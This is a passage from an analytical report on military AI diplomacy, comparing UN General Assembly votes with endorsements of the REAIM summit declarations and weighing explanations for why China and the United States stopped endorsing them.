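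South Korea is one of them. Its ambassador, Song Si-Jin, proposed that states use the following months to work out next steps for the Assembly to discuss in the autumn. His proposal probably led to the "structured dialogue" in the October resolution, which South Korea co-sponsored.

### How the votes compare with the summit list

Resolution 80/58 is the best UN vote to compare with the Pathways, because it took place only two months before the A Coruña summit. Of the UN's 193 members, 148 are not on the Pathways list. Ten of those voted against the resolution or abstained, and at most 16 did not vote. At least 122 states therefore voted for a UN text on military AI but have not endorsed the Pathways.

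None of the ten states that voted against the resolution or abstained has endorsed the Pathways. A vote in favour is a much weaker guide to whether a state has endorsed them, since at most 27% of the states that voted for the resolution have done so.

Small ministries could explain many of the 122 cases, but hardly those of the G20 countries. Of the ten G20 countries missing from the Pathways list, Russia and the United States voted against 80/58, and Argentina and Saudi Arabia abstained. The other six (Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Mexico and South Africa) neither opposed it nor abstained. Mexico's absence from the list is particularly hard to read as a sign of wanting fewer limits, because Mexico was at the same time promoting the nuclear resolution, whose requests go further than anything in the Pathways.

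The five EU members missing from the list neither opposed resolution 80/58 nor abstained on it, so a general dislike of international texts on military AI is unlikely to explain their absence. One of the five, Poland, abstained the same day on a separate resolution about autonomous weapons, which may point to a narrower concern. But Turkey also abstained on that resolution and still endorsed the Pathways.

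### Do these states prefer the UN?

Some of the same states do, as a number of governments said in the consultations that Afina summarised. China also puts effort into the UN as a venue. In autumn 2026, for the fourth time since 2021, it submitted its own resolution on the peaceful use of technology, which calls for a stronger UN role, according to *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026), the Chinese business outlet 第一财经's report on a foreign ministry briefing. The Assembly adopted it in early December. The foreign ministry's spokesman also used the occasion to criticise export controls, 万 and 曹 (2026) report in *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向*.

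The gap of 122 states can't measure how common this preference is. Isolating the effect of the forum would require putting the same text to governments in both places, which nobody has done. The main practical step in 80/58 was a meeting, which states could skip, as the United States did. The Pathways includes practical requests to defence ministries, such as legal reviews. A ministry that found those requests unwelcome could support the UN resolution without inconsistency, and would have been just as reluctant if the requests had come from the UN.

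Support in the General Assembly varied with the text. On one day in December 2025, 167 states voted for the resolution on military AI, 164 for the one on autonomous weapons and 118 for the one on nuclear command. China voted for the first and abstained on the other two, so its support depends on more than whether a text comes from the UN.

Voting in favour is also much easier than endorsing a summit declaration, which needs separate clearance for a single document. The First Committee adopted 63 drafts in 2025, and the delegations that regularly deal with them were already present. Joining a large majority on a mild text also attracts little notice.

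Still, some UN texts on AI meet substantial opposition. In November 2026, the Assembly's economic committee approved a draft on the governance of non-military AI by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the European Union objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The draft would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together on AI governance. The lopsided vote for resolution 80/58 therefore suggests that very few governments found anything in it worth opposing.

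The UN's procedure also lets a state support a text while rejecting parts of it. India (2025) voted for 80/58 in committee but abstained on two of its paragraphs, because it does not accept obligations under human rights law in armed conflict, where it considers the laws of war to apply. Such votes are routine. In the First Committee that year, delegations requested 160 votes on drafts or parts of drafts, although only 49 drafts went to a recorded vote. The summits don't offer this option, so a government that declines to endorse a declaration because of one sentence will look, in a comparison of totals, like one that prefers the UN.

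## Why did China endorse in 2023 but not in 2024 or 2026?

China endorsed the Call to Action in 2023 but neither of the later declarations, and its officials appear never to have said publicly why. The explanation that best fits China's conduct is that it accepts broad principles on military AI but avoids more specific requests in texts that other governments have drafted. No Chinese official has confirmed this inference. Two popular explanations, the Blueprint's nuclear clause and rivalry with the United States, fit the record less well.

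### What China did and said at the three summits

Tan Jian, the Chinese ambassador to the Netherlands, led the delegation in The Hague. He urged other governments to treat the UN as the "main channel" for governing AI and to give developing countries a larger voice, according to SHINE's *China attaches great importance to AI security governance*. He also objected to "man-made barriers" in science and technology, a phrase Chinese diplomats often use for measures such as American export controls. China endorsed the Call to Action the same day. *China urges unity of all nations for 'responsible' use of military AI* (2023), published by the state broadcaster CGTN, reported the endorsement and described the text as a modest but tangible result. It also quoted Jessica Dorsey, a law professor at Utrecht, who complained that states could still develop military AI "in any way they see fit" as long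 as they called it responsible.

Ma Shengkun, a deputy director general in the foreign ministry's arms control department, led the delegation in Seoul. He asked all countries, especially the major powers, to avoid miscalculation and an arms race, and he recommended risk assessments and training for personnel, according to Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China's principles of AI governance at summit* (2024). At the ministerial roundtable, China drew attention to its own governance initiative, the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada reports. South Korea's foreign ministry also invited the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing to the summit, where CISS (2024) ran its own session with speakers from Peking University, UNIDIR and the American AI company Anthropic.

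The closest thing to an official explanation came at a press briefing the next day, when the Shanghai broadcaster Dragon TV asked for details of China's attendance. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, replied that China had sent a delegation "upon invitation" and had set out five principles: prudence and responsibility, AI for good, a people-centred approach, agile governance and multilateralism (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024*, 2024). She did not mention the Blueprint, as Fox News (2024) pointed out. The Chinese embassy in Seoul did not immediately answer a request for comment from AFP. Global Times, a party-owned newspaper, accused Reuters and other foreign media of having "hyped" China's absence from the list, but did not explain the absence either.

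Li Chijiang, who holds the same rank as Ma in the same department, led the delegation to A Coruña. According to the ministry readout relayed in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, he went through the same five principles and said China would continue to bring AI into its armed forces according to its security needs, while staying out of an arms race and keeping its policy transparent. The readout doesn't explain why China didn't endorse the Pathways. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, spoke on a panel about confidence-building measures, according to CISS's *Xiao Qian Invited to Attend the Third REAIM Summit* (2026).

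China therefore kept attending after it stopped endorsing, and it didn't obviously downgrade its delegations. This rules out a few innocent explanations for why it didn't endorse. China was invited, sent a delegation and had a specialised department to read the text, and it could have added its name to either list of endorsers in the following months.

### What China asks of other states

China has published several documents on military AI that address many of the same issues as the summit declarations. The most comprehensive is the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), which China submitted to CCW member states. China followed it with a working paper on autonomous weapons (2022). In October 2023, Xi Jinping launched the Global AI Governance Initiative, which is mostly about civilian AI but includes an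 appeal to all countries, especially major ones, to develop and use military AI prudently and responsibly.

China's most recent full statement is the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025). China wrote it for the UN Secretary-General's 2025 report on military AI (A/80/78), which gathered states' views under resolution 79/239. The table compares China's requests with the closest ones in the summit declarations.

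| Subject | What China asks of all states | What the declarations ask |
|---|---|---|
| Control of weapons | Weapon systems "must be under human control", and people should be able to suspend them at any time (2021) | Human judgement and control over the use of force (Blueprint) |
| Law | New weapons and methods of warfare must comply with the laws of war (2021) | Legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons (Pathways) |
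| Testing | A system of testing and assessment based on levels of risk (2025) | Robust testing, written into doctrine and procurement (Pathways) |
| Responsibility | Humans bear final responsibility, with accountability mechanisms and training for operators (2021) | States and individuals bear responsibility (Pathways) |
| Information on oversight | Dialogue and exchanges, without details (2021 and 2025) | Voluntary sharing of oversight arrangements and review methods (Pathways) |
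| Nuclear weapons | Nothing | Human control over decisions to use them (Blueprint) |

China could endorse the summit wording on the first four subjects without contradicting anything it has published. Its own language on human control of weapons is stronger than the Blueprint's. The two documents differ more from the declarations in how they treat information about oversight, where China is vague, and nuclear weapons, which neither document mentions.

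China also makes demands that are aimed fairly openly at the United States. The 2021 paper opposes seeking "absolute military advantage" and "overstretching the notion of national security" to restrict trade in technology. Both documents also set a condition on how states should make rules. The 2021 paper refers to a "universal international regime", and the 2025 submission refers to frameworks with broad participation and extensive consensus. A summit that leaves Russia out and publishes its text without a vote doesn't meet that condition, but neither did the 2023 summit in The Hague, whose text China endorsed.

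### What was different in 2023

An explanation for China's change of course needs to identify something that changed. The table lists the main candidates.

| | The Hague, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | A Coruña, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China endorsed | Yes | No | No |
| United States endorsed | Yes | Yes | No |
| Main host is a US ally | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear clause in the text | No | Yes | No |
| Request concerning legal reviews | No | Yes, mild | Yes, firmer |
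| UN resolution on military AI in general already adopted | No | No | Yes |
| China has its own global AI initiative | No | Yes | Yes |

Only two of these conditions separate 2023 from both later summits. The texts had become more specific (legal reviews are a convenient marker of this), and China had launched its own initiative. These differences may explain why China stopped endorsing, but three summits are very few cases, and China may have had different reasons in 2024 and 2026.

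### The nuclear clause

The nuclear clause got most of the attention in 2024. Fortune ran an AFP story under the headline *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024), which presented one sentence of a broad document as the whole agreement.

The suspicion had some basis. The White House had disclosed before the summit that China would not commit to reserving nuclear decisions for humans, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024). Tong Zhao, a nuclear expert at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the South China Morning Post that Chinese nuclear experts mostly support the principle, but that the government may fear accepting it would bring pressure to reveal more about its weapons and the systems that command them. His comments appear in APLN's *Why US-China Rivalry 'Impedes' Global Efforts to Regulate Artificial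 Intelligence*.

Two months after Seoul, China accepted the principle anyway. Xi and Joe Biden met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary made the same point.

A journalist then asked Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, whether China's position had changed since it declined to endorse in Seoul. "I can't speak to their decision-making," Sullivan (2024) replied in *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*. He said only that the two governments had not had this agreement when Xi and Biden met at Woodside, California, in November 2023, and that they had it now. Beijing may have changed its mind, but his answer is equally consistent with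 China having had no great objection to the principle and preferring to concede it directly to Washington, after months of reported Chinese resistance to nuclear arms talks (GZERO Media, *China says no to AI-powered nukes*).

The Lima statement makes the nuclear explanation much weaker but doesn't rule it out, because the Blueprint's clause is broader. Xi and Biden referred to the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Blueprint also covers actions that inform that decision, which could include analyzing warning data.

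That difference matters to China in particular. Alex Lewis Richter writes in a 2025 article for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, that the US Defense Department believes China is building sensors that would let it launch a retaliatory strike before an incoming warhead explodes. A leader would have only minutes to decide. Some Chinese experts therefore want AI to sift the sensor data, separate real alarms from false ones and suggest possible responses. Others warn that an adversary could deceive such a system, or that it would be unreliable because so little training data exists. China could agree to the Lima sentence while its experts continued this argument, since a human would still decide.

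Still, the Blueprint doesn't forbid AI in early warning. It calls for human control and involvement, which a system that flags possible launches for officers to check could satisfy. It is unclear how much the wording would have constrained China, partly because states have no agreed definition of "human control" in nuclear matters, as SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) notes. A cautious government might have disliked the clause because its meaning was unsettled.

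A bigger problem for this explanation is that the 2026 Pathways has no nuclear clause, and China still didn't endorse it. The 2026 endorsers say they are building on the Blueprint, so China may have been unwilling to approve the earlier clause indirectly. This is possible, but a reference to an earlier non-binding text would be a weak reason not to endorse. The nuclear clause may have contributed to China's decision in Seoul, but it is a poor explanation for its decision in A Coruña.

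### More specific requests

In Seoul, the Dutch defence minister, Brekelmans, said that the first summit had been about "creating shared understanding" and that governments were now "getting more towards action" (DW, *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use*, 2024). In the same report, Giacomo Persi Paoli of UNIDIR warned that many countries might not want to engage if the process went "too fast, too soon". Zhao said much the same about China, telling the South China Morning Post that Beijing joins international discussions but is extremely cautious about specific commitments that could "tie its hands" later. He also thought it hard to tell whether the nuclear clause had been the main obstacle, because the Blueprint contained many other commitments China was not ready to make.

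China's behaviour in the autumn of 2023 supports him. That November it endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, a British-hosted text on the risks of advanced AI. In *AI deal shows China and US can work together on tech regulation*, Sim reported this as a sign that the two powers could cooperate. Less than two weeks later, 45 states joined the American Political Declaration, which contains ten measures on military AI, but China did not. In *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join*, Wang reported analysts' view that China was more interested in multilateral discussion than in agreeing to limit its military options. So in 2023, before Seoul, China had already accepted two general texts and avoided a more detailed military one. The comparison is imperfect because Washington led the Political Declaration, which gave China an obvious reason to stay out.

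China's own papers provide the strongest evidence against this explanation. Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026) lists human oversight of weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and training among the principles of the Pathways. Ma had recommended two of these in Seoul, and human control of weapons has been Chinese policy since at least 2021. China is unlikely to find principles it already supports intolerable because others propose them.

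Giving the advice is different in practice, though, from being on a list of states that have accepted it. China chooses the terms of its own position papers and decides later what "human control" means. When it endorses a summit declaration, other endorsers can ask what it has done about legal reviews, or invite it to share its methods. The sharing is voluntary, but declining would attract attention. The Pathways raises the possibility of visits to facilities, which goes well beyond anything in China's papers. So China would probably find it hardest to accept the parts of the declarations about showing other governments what it does. That would also fit Zhao's point about nuclear transparency.

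Jin Liang, a reporter at Beijing Daily, gave almost the opposite account after A Coruña. According to Geopolitechs, Jin wrote that China thought the principle of "responsible use" was too vague, and that both powers saw the declaration as incomplete and of limited value because it had no practical force. If so, China stayed out because the text required too little. But Jin also wrote that China needed to protect its freedom to develop and deploy military AI and wanted to avoid unreasonable constraints. It is hard to object to the same text both for requiring too little and for constraining too much. Vagueness also didn't stop China in 2023, when it endorsed the vaguest of the three declarations. Beijing Daily is the newspaper of the city's Communist Party committee, so Jin's article is a good guide to which explanations are acceptable in China, though it is not an official account of the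 decision.

### Keeping military options open

The motive behind the previous explanation is the desire for military freedom, since a government without that desire would have no reason to fear specific requests. Many observers attribute this motive to China. Arthur Herman of the Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank, told Fox News that Chinese leaders see multilateral efforts of this kind as attempts to limit their use of AI to gain a military edge. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada wrote that "some observers" suspect China may want to integrate AI into its forces as quickly as possible to compete with the United States.

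There is some direct evidence of China's motive. Li told the summit in A Coruña that China would press ahead with military AI. Jinghan Zeng, a professor who gave evidence to a UK Parliament committee, described a slight tension between China's diplomatic and military agendas. Its diplomats have repeatedly called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, while the state has encouraged military innovation with AI. Zeng's account would explain why China publishes papers with strong language on human control but avoids milder declarations. Diplomats write the papers, but the armed forces presumably have a say when the state is asked to accept a list of practices.

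But this motive alone doesn't explain the change, because China already wanted a strong military in February 2023, when it endorsed. The motive is also too easy to apply, since a wish to keep options open is consistent with almost any large state's refusal. And non-binding declarations restrict states very little. The United States endorsed the Blueprint in 2024, and no one has shown that it gave up any weapons programme as a result.

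A preference for non-interference in its armed forces would roughly explain why China endorsed only the first text. In 2023, endorsement put almost no demands on China and gave it a place among the responsible powers. The later texts set somewhat higher expectations, on force and nuclear weapons in 2024 and on reviews, testing and information in 2026. China's UN votes in December 2025 fit the same pattern, since it supported the mild general resolution and abstained on the two sharper ones.

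### A process run by American partners

Zhao also suggested that Beijing may not want to support a mostly Western-led event hosted by an American ally. Herman thought China is always wary of agreements it did not help to design. Chinese writers have made similar complaints. Zhu Rongsheng and Su Shi (2023) argue, in an article for Tsinghua that discusses the Hague summit, that the United States and Europe use "soft rules" to build up their own advantages. Jin wrote in 2026 that the existing framework could entrench Western technological dominance.

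These complaints are probably sincere, but they apply at least as well to the 2023 summit, where China endorsed. American allies organised that summit too, and for Seoul they brought in Kenya and Singapore, which should have made the process a little more acceptable. China also endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, at a summit hosted by one of Washington's closest allies, and supported the UN resolution on military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored in 2025.

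Zhao also suggested that China wanted to avoid a proposition it knew Russia opposed. But the organisers had left Russia out in 2023 too, and China still endorsed that year. China also supported the 2025 resolution, which Russia voted against.

Herman's point about design is better than the one about hosts. According to the White House readout, the two presidents in Lima also stressed the need to develop "AI technology in the military field in a prudent and responsible manner". That phrase matches China's 2021 position paper word for word. The American account of Lima therefore places the sentence on nuclear weapons beside language China was already using, whereas the Blueprint was the host's text. Zhao and Herman are both guessing about motives, but the overlap in wording is on record, and it suggests that China may care more about who writes the text than about which country hosts.

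China's own initiative could have had a similar effect. Six of the seven documents in *Artificial Intelligence Issues*, a list by the arms control department of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, date from after the Hague summit. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada suggests that Beijing may feel it already has a large role in shaping global norms. A government promoting its own framework has less to gain from joining another. But the United States had its own Political Declaration and still endorsed the summit declarations of 2023 and 2024. China had also been urging others to adopt its Global Security Initiative since its 2022 working paper on autonomous weapons, months before it endorsed the Call to Action.

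### A preference for the UN

At every stage, Chinese officials have asked for the UN to play a leading role. Tan did so in The Hague and Li in A Coruña. In June 2026, at the UN exchange in Geneva, the disarmament ambassador Shen Jian called for a consensus-based framework with universal participation, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). This is the only one of the six explanations that China's official statements consistently support.

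China's support for the UN has been too steady to explain why it endorsed in 2023 but not later. Tan called the UN the main channel at the same summit where China endorsed a declaration made outside it. China also endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and made a bilateral statement in Lima despite this preference. In its 2025 submission, China said it would "welcome the development of inclusive platforms" for discussion, so it does not rule out talks elsewhere. It may doubt that REAIM is inclusive enough, but it has not said so in any of the statements above.

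In 2023 there was no General Assembly resolution on military AI in general, so a state that wanted to show goodwill on the subject had few places to do so besides the summit. By February 2026 there were two such resolutions and a UN meeting was scheduled, so China could reasonably have concluded that it no longer needed the summits. Harjani and Liu of RSIS reject the idea that the UN track caused the divergence in A Coruña, pointing out that the same two governments sponsor both tracks. This shows that the sponsors meant the tracks to be complementary, but not that China treated them that way. The UN track still does little to explain China's refusal to endorse in Seoul, because the first resolution came after that summit.

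### Rivalry with the United States

The timing of China's 2023 endorsement weakens the most common explanation for the change, which is poor relations with the United States. China endorsed the Call to Action on 16 February 2023, twelve days after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina. By the time of the shootdown, the US secretary of state had already called off a visit to Beijing, and Washington had imposed sweeping controls on the sale of advanced chips to China four months earlier.

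US-China relations were calmer by September 2024. According to the White House readout from Lima, high-level military talks had resumed over the previous year, and each country had co-sponsored the other's UN resolution on AI. If hostility between the two countries determined whether China endorsed, China would have stayed out of the 2023 declaration and endorsed the 2024 one.

Zhao offered a narrower version, in which China delays joining international rules in protest at chip controls. Xi certainly objected to the controls, and Sullivan confirmed that Xi raised them in Lima. But Xi accepted the nuclear sentence at the same meeting, so his objection did not prevent an agreement on military AI. The controls could still have been a reason to deny an American ally the small favour of endorsing the declaration at a summit it was hosting, but nobody has produced evidence that they were.

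Rivalry with the United States arguably gave China a reason to endorse in 2026. Harjani and Liu mention that relations between the two countries were deteriorating before the A Coruña summit. Because the United States did not endorse, China could have presented itself as the responsible superpower while giving up very little. It clearly wanted that image. Five weeks after the summit, defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin attacked the American military's unrestricted use of AI and warned against letting algorithms decide who lives and dies, as reported in Tencent News' *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控* (2026). His criticism would have been more persuasive if China had endorsed.

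Rivalry with the United States doesn't explain why China declined to endorse in 2024. The rivalry argument is that China won't accept limits its main competitor refuses. Jin makes a version of it and, like Brekelmans, calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma. The argument fits 2023, when both powers endorsed, and 2026, when neither did. But in 2024 the United States had accepted the Blueprint, so China could have had the mutual restraint it was supposedly waiting for. The rivalry also didn't stop the two governments from talking about AI. In May 2026, as Xi and Donald Trump prepared to meet in Beijing, experts were discussing a hotline for AI crises, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*.

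### Which explanations survive

The strongest explanation is that the declarations became more detailed and China wanted to keep its military freedom. This accounts for all three choices and for China's votes at the UN. I think it is probable at most, because the evidence is a pattern of behaviour and the judgement of a few outside experts. Zhao is the best qualified of them, and he was commenting only on Seoul. The overlap between the declarations and China's own papers is still a real problem for this explanation. The most likely answer is that China objects more to being answerable to others for a practice than to the practice itself.

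The nuclear clause ranks next, as a possible contributing reason in 2024 only. The White House's disclosure before Seoul is evidence that China had reservations, and the Blueprint's wording was broader than what Xi accepted in Lima. China's preferences for the UN and for texts it has helped to write probably made endorsing less attractive at all three summits. Those preferences can't explain why China endorsed only the first declaration unless the later texts were also harder for it to accept.

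Rivalry with the United States and the identity of the hosts are the weakest of the six explanations for the change, since both factors were already present in The Hague. The April 2027 summit in Nairobi could provide a better test. If Kenya offers a short declaration of general principles and China endorses it, that would greatly strengthen the case that specific requests were the obstacle. If China doesn't endorse even that, it is more likely to be objecting to the summits themselves.

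## Why did the United States endorse in 2023 and 2024 but not in 2026?

Donald Trump's return to office in January 2025 is by far the best explanation for why the United States stopped endorsing. The Biden administration treated voluntary norms on military AI as an American project. Under Trump, the government stopped work on that project, voted against a UN resolution much like one it had supported a year earlier, and didn't endorse Pathways. No American official appears to have said publicly why the United States didn't endorse in A Coruña, so this explanation is inferred from what the administration said and did elsewhere.

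### Washington's own declaration

The United States endorsed the Call to Action in The Hague on 16 February 2023 and launched the Political Declaration there the same day. States that endorse the Declaration accept ten guiding principles and seven other commitments, according to the University of Maryland's *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI*. None of these is legally binding.

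Most of the principles concern how a defence ministry builds and supervises its systems. Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024) summarises them. Armed forces should review AI systems for compliance with the laws of war, put senior officials in charge of oversight and reduce unintended bias. They should train personnel in what a system can and can't do, and keep documentation that others can audit. Each system should have well-defined uses, rigorous testing and safeguards against failure, including a way for people to shut it off. States that accept all this can still develop autonomous weapons, and the Biden administration wanted to keep that option.

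Support for the Political Declaration grew quickly. It had 32 endorsers on 1 November 2023, according to *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a commentary from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy. *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023) put the total at 47 later that month. It reached 54 in March 2024, and in October the deputy defence secretary, Kathleen Hicks, said it was close to 60, according to DefenseScoop's *Nearly 60 militaries now endorse U.S.-launched pledge on ‘responsible AI’*. By then the declaration had roughly as many endorsers as the Blueprint.

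The endorsing states have held only one plenary, at the University of Maryland on 19 and 20 March 2024. Harjani dates it to November 2024, but the university co-hosted the meeting and Breaking Defense reported on it the following week, so March is right. The 161 participants came from 60 countries, of which 46 had endorsed the declaration and 14 were observers. They formed three working groups:

| Working group | Led by | Subjects |
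|---|---|---|
| Assurance | United States, Bahrain | Well-defined uses, testing, safeguards against failure |
| Accountability | Canada, Portugal | Training, auditable documentation, appropriate care by personnel |
| Oversight | Austria | Legal reviews, supervision by senior officials, unintended bias |

The groups were to work for a year and prepare for a second plenary in 2025. Pentagon staff also demonstrated the Responsible AI Toolkit, online guidance the department had published the previous November. Madeline Mortelmans, then acting assistant secretary of defense, told Breaking Defense it was important that the declaration was "not just a piece of paper".

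American officials saw the summits as a complement to this work. Mallory Stewart, who was responsible for arms control at the State Department, told Breaking Defense that the UN brought together all countries on all issues, the REAIM summits included campaigners and other outsiders, and the Political Declaration let governments talk to each other in private. The administration had deliberately left military uses out of its own UN resolution on AI that March, but a senior official said there were plenty of other places to discuss them, "including in the UN system".

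Endorsing the Blueprint six months later was easy for the United States. South Korean officials said it covered much of the same ground as the American declaration, according to Dawn's *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in military*. The endorsement also let Washington support an ally's summit while giving up little.

### What changed in 2025

The second plenary of the Political Declaration never took place. Harjani writes that the change of administration paused all efforts to advance the declaration. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, published in the week of the A Coruña summit, reports that the process had stopped.

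On 6 November 2025, the United States voted in the First Committee against the general resolution on military AI, after supporting its predecessor in 2024. Klare gives this date, while Just Security places the vote in October. Klare connects the change to Trump's call for the United States to win a "race" for global dominance in AI, and to the technology industry's claims that even mild international controls would hold back its most advanced models.

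The Department of War, as the administration now calls the Defense Department, published an AI strategy on 9 January 2026, less than four weeks before the summit. According to Just Security, the strategy mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle. The department wants "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism", and the only limit it accepts on the use of AI is that it be lawful. The administration also dismisses the rules-based international order as a "cloud-castle" abstraction in its new National Defense Strategy. Before anyone had seen the list of endorsers, Just Security concluded that Washington was not interested in building international norms or helping others apply responsible AI principles.

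### The explanation of vote

The United States gave its fullest official account of the new policy in its *Explanation of vote* from November 2025. The delegation said the administration would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It called any attempt to decide the future of AI at the UN a "gross violation of national sovereignty" that would also stifle innovation, and warned of centralised control over American "warfighters".

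The delegation objected that the resolution, which mainly provided for a three-day meeting in Geneva, "risks starting down" a path towards global governance. It did not object to any particular paragraph. The sovereignty argument is therefore about a regime that doesn't exist yet, since neither the resolution nor the meeting could impose a duty on the United States. The innovation argument has the same weakness, and the delegation didn't explain how an exchange of views would slow anyone's research. But the fear of a precedent has some basis. Many governments at the Geneva meeting wanted a new UN process, as Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) reports, and some of them want it to lead to binding law.

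The same speech also shows that the administration can accept UN work on a sensitive technology, though it treated AI much more harshly. The delegation joined the consensus on a resolution about the security of information and communications technology and recognised the significance of the UN's new permanent mechanism on the subject. It still demanded that costs stay low, complained about references to gender and the Sustainable Development Goals, and repeated that it did not accept several paragraphs of the group's final report.

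The delegation also said the United States needed no outside rules because it was already the "gold standard" for using AI. As evidence, it cited the United States being first to have a military policy on autonomy in weapon systems and a set of ethical principles for AI in military operations. The Pentagon adopted the ethical principles during Trump's first term. The delegation did not mention the Political Declaration, the obvious example of American leadership abroad.

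### Talks "outside the UN"

The delegation also said it welcomed "engagement with nations on this topic outside the UN". The REAIM summits are held outside the UN, so the November vote didn't necessarily mean the United States would refuse to endorse in February.

The two may be compatible, because a state can engage without endorsing. The United States sent a delegation to A Coruña, which was arguably all it had offered to do. The sentence may also have been mostly a courtesy to the resolution's sponsors, the Netherlands and South Korea, which the United States thanked for their engagement. The United States gave no example of the talks it had in mind, and the best American example had been idle since early 2025.

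Another possibility is that Washington no longer regarded the summits as fully outside the UN. The 2024 resolution drew on the first two summit declarations, and the Pathways mentions the General Assembly's work. Alberto Ucelay of the Spanish foreign ministry closed the Spanish summit by insisting that its conclusions should feed into UN debates, according to *Artificial Intelligence in the Service of Peace* (2026), an article in the Spanish defence ministry's magazine, Revista Española de Defensa. A government that feared a UN regime for military AI could have expected the Pathways to contribute to one. However, no American official has made this argument on record, and Just Security observes that the United States has not rejected REAIM in the way it has rejected a UN role in governing AI.

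### The American delegation in A Coruña

It is unclear who led the American delegation. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *REAIM Summit 2026 Program* (2026), dated three days before the opening, does not identify any speaker as an American official. The Americans it lists include Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, and the researchers Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn. *Revista Española de Defensa* reports that the Spanish defence minister met her counterparts from Bolivia, Cape Verde, Kenya, North Macedonia and Mauritania, but does not mention a meeting with an American counterpart.

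Horowitz and Kahn write in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that the US delegation was substantially smaller than the one in Seoul. China's was too, although its leader held the same rank as in 2024. Horowitz worked at the Pentagon under Biden, so he has some stake in the policy that the new administration dropped, but the size of a delegation is easy to observe.

Reuters reported from the summit that the United States had opted out, but included no explanation from the US government. China, by contrast, published a summary of its position after the summit. The United States has still not endorsed the declaration, according to the list kept by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

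### Does the United States still adhere to the Political Declaration?

The United States still adheres to the Political Declaration, but only formally. It has not announced a withdrawal, as far as anyone has reported. In July 2026, Just Security described the American effort as suspended and Harjani described it as paused, both of which leave room for a return.

In practice the commitment looks empty. A state shows that it is serious about a non-binding text it has endorsed by continuing the work, or at least by repeating the commitment. The current administration has stopped the work, and there is no sign that it has repeated the commitment. The omission in the November speech is significant because the delegation was listing American achievements on exactly this subject.

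American forces may well continue to follow some of the principles. The Pentagon had its own policies on autonomy and AI ethics before 2023 and doesn't need an international declaration to apply them. But the point of the plenary and the working groups was for governments to accept questions from one another about their policies, and the United States can keep its own policies without doing that.

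### The content of the Pathways

The text of the Pathways does little to explain why the United States refused to endorse it, because much of the text resembles what Washington had asked other states to accept. The table compares the two documents on the main practical points.

| Subject | US-led Political Declaration | Pathways to Action |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Legal reviews for compliance with the laws of war | Legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons, means and methods |
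| Testing | Rigorous testing for explicit, well-defined uses | Robust testing, with each system linked to its validated uses |
| Records | Transparent and auditable documentation | Audit trails and incident reporting |
| Personnel | Training in the capabilities and limits of systems | Training and education for personnel |
| Supervision | Oversight by senior officials | Clear chains of command and a national focal point |
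| Contact between governments | Private talks among endorsing states | Voluntary sharing of information, with visits to facilities as a possibility |

The last row contains the most plausible reason for an American objection. Officials might not want to discuss visits to their facilities, even voluntary ones. But the Pentagon willingly showed its toolkit to dozens of governments in Maryland, and a state can endorse the Pathways without ever hosting a visit.

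The Pathways was in one respect easier for the United States to accept than the Blueprint, because it lacks the Blueprint's nuclear clause, which the United States had endorsed.

The wording on human judgement shouldn't have been an obstacle either. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that in the 2025 talks on autonomous weapons, the United States argued that human judgement and control are useful guidance for complying with the laws of war, but not existing legal requirements. A government with that view could endorse the Pathways paragraph on decision-support systems as guidance without changing its legal position.

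Yasmin Afina told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable with more concrete policies. She didn't name any country, but her remark could apply to the United States. If it does, the new administration is uncomfortable with practices that the United States was promoting until the end of 2024. That again suggests the decision not to endorse came from the change of administration rather than the drafting in Spain.

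### Strained relations with Europe

Relations between the United States and its European allies were very bad at the time of the summit. RSIS mentions fears that the United States would annex Greenland, along with disputes over Ukraine and the regulation of large technology companies. Horowitz and Kahn see the weak support for the Pathways as part of a wider split, "especially between the United States and Europe".

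Most of the evidence for this explanation concerns other countries. Delegates blamed transatlantic tension for some states' hesitation, but they did not say that Washington refused to endorse in order to punish Spain or the Netherlands, and nobody else has shown that it did.

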